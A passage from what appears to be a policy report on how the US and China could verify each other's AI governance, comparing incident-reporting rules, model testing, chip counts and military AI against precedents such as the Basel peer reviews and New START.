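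All these findings would come from public documents. The next table shows what the reviewers could and could not check from them.

| Question | Could public documents answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which companies must report? | Yes, unless the rule uses a secret threshold |
| Which incidents must they report, how soon and to whom? | Yes |
| What is the penalty for silence? | Yes |
| Did companies report every incident they discovered? | No |
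| Did the authorities warn the other country when they should have? | Only if both governments kept and compared records |
| How dangerous was the stolen model? | No, because this requires test results or the model itself |

California will publish anonymous yearly summaries, but the individual reports are confidential. If a summary lists no incidents, a Chinese reviewer cannot tell whether there were none or nobody reported them. Chinese banks created a similar problem by hiding bad loans, and the peer reviews did not uncover it.

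The two governments could check a little more without access to any models. They could exchange the number of reports they had received and the average delay, or send a practice alert through the incident channel and time the response. But a government that answered a practice alert might still stay silent in a real emergency that embarrassed it.

### Which AI matters need the least access?

The table orders matters by how much outsiders would need to see, starting with the least. The order is a judgment, and a government could move a matter down the list by classifying more of it.

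| Matter | What outsiders would need to see | Main security obstacle | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on incident reporting and safety plans | Published rules | Secret thresholds | Basel peer reviews |
| Methods of testing models | Results from a model that anyone can download | Few, if the tests avoid weapons and hacking | The Basel Committee's technical groups |
| Whether companies follow their own safety procedures | Internal records, with some parts hidden | Trade secrets and work for the government | American inspections of Chinese auditors |
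| The number of advanced chips in a data centre | The site and its equipment | Military users, and chips obtained despite export controls | New START |
| What an unreleased model can do | The model, or detailed test results | Weaknesses in codes and infrastructure, and the risk of copying | None close |
| AI in weapons and military command | Weapons, software and orders | Almost everything about it | None close |

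The Basel case is directly relevant to the first two rows of the table. The third and fourth rows require inspectors, so the audit agreement and New START are better guides there. China accepted the audit inspections only under a serious threat. Nothing in the record of bank supervision suggests that either government would open what the last two rows cover to the other.

The AI risks that both governments have the strongest shared interest in reducing can be among the hardest to test for jointly. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may be the easiest subjects for early technical exchanges, since neither government wants third parties to learn how to make such weapons. It considers hacking more sensitive because Washington accuses China of attacking American infrastructure and stealing technology. Yet American tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge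 take place in Top Secret conditions, so the two governments could hardly run them together.

They might be able to share safeguards instead. Anthropic and the US nuclear agency jointly developed classifiers, programs that detect dangerous nuclear questions, and are sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. A Chinese company could in principle build a similar filter from the published method without seeing Anthropic's model or the classified test results.
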